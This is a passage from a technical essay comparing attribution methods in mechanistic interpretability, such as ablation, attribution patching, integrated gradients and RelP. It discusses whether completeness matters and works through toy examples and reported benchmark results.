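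Contrary to the reply, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions and does not bound any single one. The proportional rule described earlier, for example, gave attributions of 150 and −135 for a total of 15. Ablation effects have no fixed sum, but each has a definite unit and cannot exceed the range of the output. The need for a meaningful scale is therefore a poor reason to demand completeness. A better reason would be wanting to say that one unit supplies 30% of another's activation, which requires shares of a total.

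The commenter also overstates the case by claiming that no sensible method is complete, since some tasks, such as splitting a bill, require dividing a total. The complaint about the baseline is stronger inside a network. Points on the straight line between the baseline and the real activations can be combinations of activations that the network never produces, and integrated gradients give the slopes there as much weight as the slopes near the real activations. Ablation can also create an unnatural state, but only at the baseline end of the line.

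### What each method measures

Let M be the output of interest, such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Let a be the activation of one part of the network on the actual input, and a′ its reference value, often its activation on a different input.

- Ablation runs the network again with a′ in place of a and lets the later layers recompute. The effect is M with a minus M with a′. Researchers call this activation patching when a′ comes from another input.
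- Attribution patching takes the gradient of M at the actual input and multiplies it by the change, (a − a′) × ∂M/∂a. This is a straight-line estimate of the ablation effect.
- Integrated gradients for one part average the gradient while only that part moves from a′ to a. The result equals the ablation effect exactly, apart from numerical error.
- Joint integrated gradients move all the parts of a layer together. The results sum to the effect of ablating all of them at once.

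The first three don't add up to a fixed total when parts interact. Whether integrated gradients are complete therefore depends on what else changes along the path.

Two small networks show the consequences. Each has two heads with activations a = b = 1, and ablating a head sets its activation to the reference value of 0. In both networks, the output M is 6 and falls to 0 when both heads are ablated. In the first, M = 6 × min(1, a + b), so either head alone is enough to keep the output at 6. In the second, M = 6 × max(0, a + b − 1), so ablating either head reduces the output to 0.

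| | Either head is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Attribution patching | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Integrated gradients, one head at a time | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |
| Joint integrated gradients | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

### Redundant parts

As with functions A and B in the first section, removing one part at a time distinguishes the two networks but gives both redundant heads a score of zero. Equal shares avoid those zeros but don't distinguish the networks. Completeness also rules out two zeros, but it allows scores of 6 and 0 as well as 3 and 3. A researcher has to ablate both heads together to discover that the heads with zero scores are redundant.

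Requiring attributions to sum to the total change in output can also hide a component's effects when that change is zero. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studies self-repair, in which later parts of a language model make up for an ablated one. Suppose a head adds 6 to the output, and a backup head adds 6 only if the first head's signal is missing. Ablating the first head leaves the output unchanged, so an attribution of zero satisfies the requirement. Attributing to connections instead gives +6 to the first head's direct connection to the output and −6 to its connection through the backup, showing two effects that cancel.

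Researchers can avoid scoring both redundant heads zero without requiring the scores to add up to a particular total. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) presents COAR, a method that ablates many components at once and finds the linear scores that best predict the outputs. If every combination counts equally, such a fit gives the Banzhaf values, which are 3 for each of the two redundant heads. For an image classifier, COAR's scores correlated highly with the effects of ablating from 1% to 45% of the components.

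### Computing cost

Under the Apollo Research post, another commenter asked whether integrated gradients are just slower than ablation. They are slower for a single connection, because ablation takes one extra forward pass (running the network once), while integrated gradients take a backward pass (calculating gradients) at each of perhaps ten steps. Those who replied argued that integrated gradients are faster for all connections between two layers of d units, where ablation takes d² forward passes and integrated gradients take a number of backward passes proportional to d.

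This depends on which effect the researcher wants. The table gives the number of passes with k steps, leaving out the initial runs that record the activations:

| | One connection | All connections, effect on the final output | All connections, effect on the next layer's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 forward | d² forward | d forward |
| Attribution patching | 1 backward | 1 backward | d backward |
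| Joint integrated gradients | k backward | k backward | kd backward |

Measuring each connection's effect on the final output by ablation takes d² forward passes, because each connection needs its own ablation. But the post is about the effect of one layer's units on the next layer's, which takes only d forward passes, because ablating one earlier unit changes all the later ones in the same run. With 1,000 units per layer and ten steps, ablation takes 1,000 forward passes and integrated gradients takes 10,000 backward passes. Integrated gradients saves passes only for effects on the final output, where ablation would take a million.

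*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives computing times for real models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so integrating over each one separately in ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which adds up to about 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. In the much smaller GPT-2, scoring all 32,491 connections on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds with attribution patching and 4.9 seconds with a joint version of integrated gradients.

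### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Attribution patching takes little compute but is often inaccurate. For example, if M = a² and a falls from 3 to 1, the output changes by −8, but the estimate from the gradient at 3 is −12. Zhang and Wang add the next term of the Taylor series, which is half the second derivative times the squared change. Here that term is +4, which corrects the estimate to exactly −8. In a network, the correction takes one more backward pass. When the change is large, they divide it into several steps and correct each one.

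They compared these estimates with actual ablation effects for attention heads in several open models. The tasks included the Mary and John sentences and the recall of facts. Their measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps | Integrated gradients, one head at a time |
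|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

Five-step correction and integrated gradients take the same amount of computation. They were statistically tied on seven of the nine tasks where the researchers ran both, and the correction did better on the other two. A single correction step made the results worse on Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were too large for one step to handle.

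The errors matter for identifying circuits. One attention head in GPT-2 that earlier research had linked to detecting repeated words ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Integrated gradients should match ablation exactly with enough steps. But on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, so something other than the number of steps must limit accuracy there.

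These results don't support choosing a complete method over an incomplete one. Zhang and Wang changed one head at a time, so their integrated gradients sum to the total of the separate ablation effects, not to the effect of ablating all the heads together. Their correction doesn't require the scores to sum to a particular total either.

### Recovering circuits

Predicting single ablations well does not guarantee a good circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *MIB* (2025), tests this with four open language models and four tasks: the name sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method scores every connection. The researchers keep the highest-scoring ones, from 0.1% of connections up to all of them, and give the rest their values from a counterfactual input, such as a sentence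 with a different name. They then calculate

faithfulness = [M(circuit) − M(nothing kept)] / [M(whole model) − M(nothing kept)].

One of their two summary scores is how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all circuit sizes, so 0 is best. They also trained a small network to implement a known circuit. For that network, they report the chance that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it, so 1 is best and guessing would give 0.5.

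| | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, moving each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

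Exact ablation was the best method on GPT-2 but performed much worse than its own approximations elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also suggest that the effect of ablating one connection may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Redundancy would cause this problem. However, a method that learns which connections to keep by ablating many at once was not the best either.

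The choice of reference value greatly affected scores. On GPT-2, attribution patching scored 0.03 with activations from the counterfactual input and 0.29 with average activations. The benchmark also tests circuits with counterfactual activations, which favours methods that use them.

Mueller and colleagues found that the version of integrated gradients that moves the input did best on average. On their other score, which rewards only parts that help the model do the task, it beat attribution patching on all 11 combinations of model and task. Its average distance from 1 over the same 11 combinations was about 0.07, compared with 0.08 for attribution patching and 0.09 for the version that moves each layer.

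The best-performing version isn't complete for internal parts. It moves the input in steps from the counterfactual to the actual one, and the network computes its activations at each step. It then averages the gradients for each part and multiplies that average by the part's total change, as if the activation had moved at a constant rate. For example, if a = x², the output is M = a², and x goes from 0 to 1, the attribution for a is 2/3, although M rises by 1. The version that moves a layer's activations directly avoids this error, and its attributions sum to the effect of patching the layer, but it performed worse on average.

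### Replacement models

Arora and colleagues tested a different rule, RelP, which enforces completeness layer by layer. It calculates gradients in a replacement model that holds attention patterns and other nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the current input. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP also halves the gradient. For example, if a gate of 3 multiplies a signal of 2, the product is 6, but multiplying each value by its gradient attributes 6 to both, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients attributes 3 to each, so the total matches the product.

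The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 to test it. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating them almost eliminated it. (Circuit researchers also call this second property completeness, but it doesn't concern whether attributions add up to a total.) RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. It was also the best attribution method in the team's tests on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

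Attribution graphs, which trace how the features active on one prompt lead to a model's answer, also rely on a linear replacement model. Arora and colleagues credit the idea partly to Ameisen and colleagues (2025). In a fully linear model, ablation, attribution patching and integrated gradients agree if they use the same baseline, and their attributions automatically sum to the total. Completeness is then no longer in dispute, but it remains uncertain how well the replacement model predicts what the real network does when a part changes.

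### Importance as resistance to ablation

Researchers who decompose a network's parameters measure each part's importance without dividing the output among the parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits weight matrices into subcomponents and gives each one a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The more one can ablate a subcomponent without changing the output, the lower its g is. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a factor that can take any value from g to 1, so a subcomponent must stay intact if g is 1 and can be partly or completely removed if g is 0.

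*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies the same definition to language models. A separate function learns to estimate the importances, and training pushes the ablated model's output to match the original's. The quality of the importances therefore depends on how well that function has learned.

The definition distinguishes the two two-head networks without giving both heads zero importance in either. When either head is enough, the output stays at 6 as long as the two factors sum to at least 1, so the importances must also sum to at least 1. They cannot both be 0 because, under the definition, the analyst can ablate all unimportant parts together. When both heads are necessary, both importances must be 1. The definition does not determine how to divide importance between substitutes, since 1 and 0 satisfy the condition as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

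### What it would take to test completeness

None of these experiments isolates the effect of completeness. RelP differs from integrated gradients in how it treats every nonlinear operation, and the two versions of integrated gradients in the benchmark follow different paths. Multiplying all of a method's scores by the same positive number to correct their total wouldn't test this either, because circuits depend only on how the scores rank.

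Completeness could still affect the ranking between layers, since fixing each layer's total determines how its scores compare with another layer's. One test would be to run RelP with and without halving the gradients at multiplications, keeping everything else the same. Another would be to change one step of the benchmark's best method, multiplying the gradient at each point along the path by the activation's actual movement instead of an equal fraction of its total change. In the example with a = x², this raises the attribution from 2/3 to 1, using the same path and almost the same computation.
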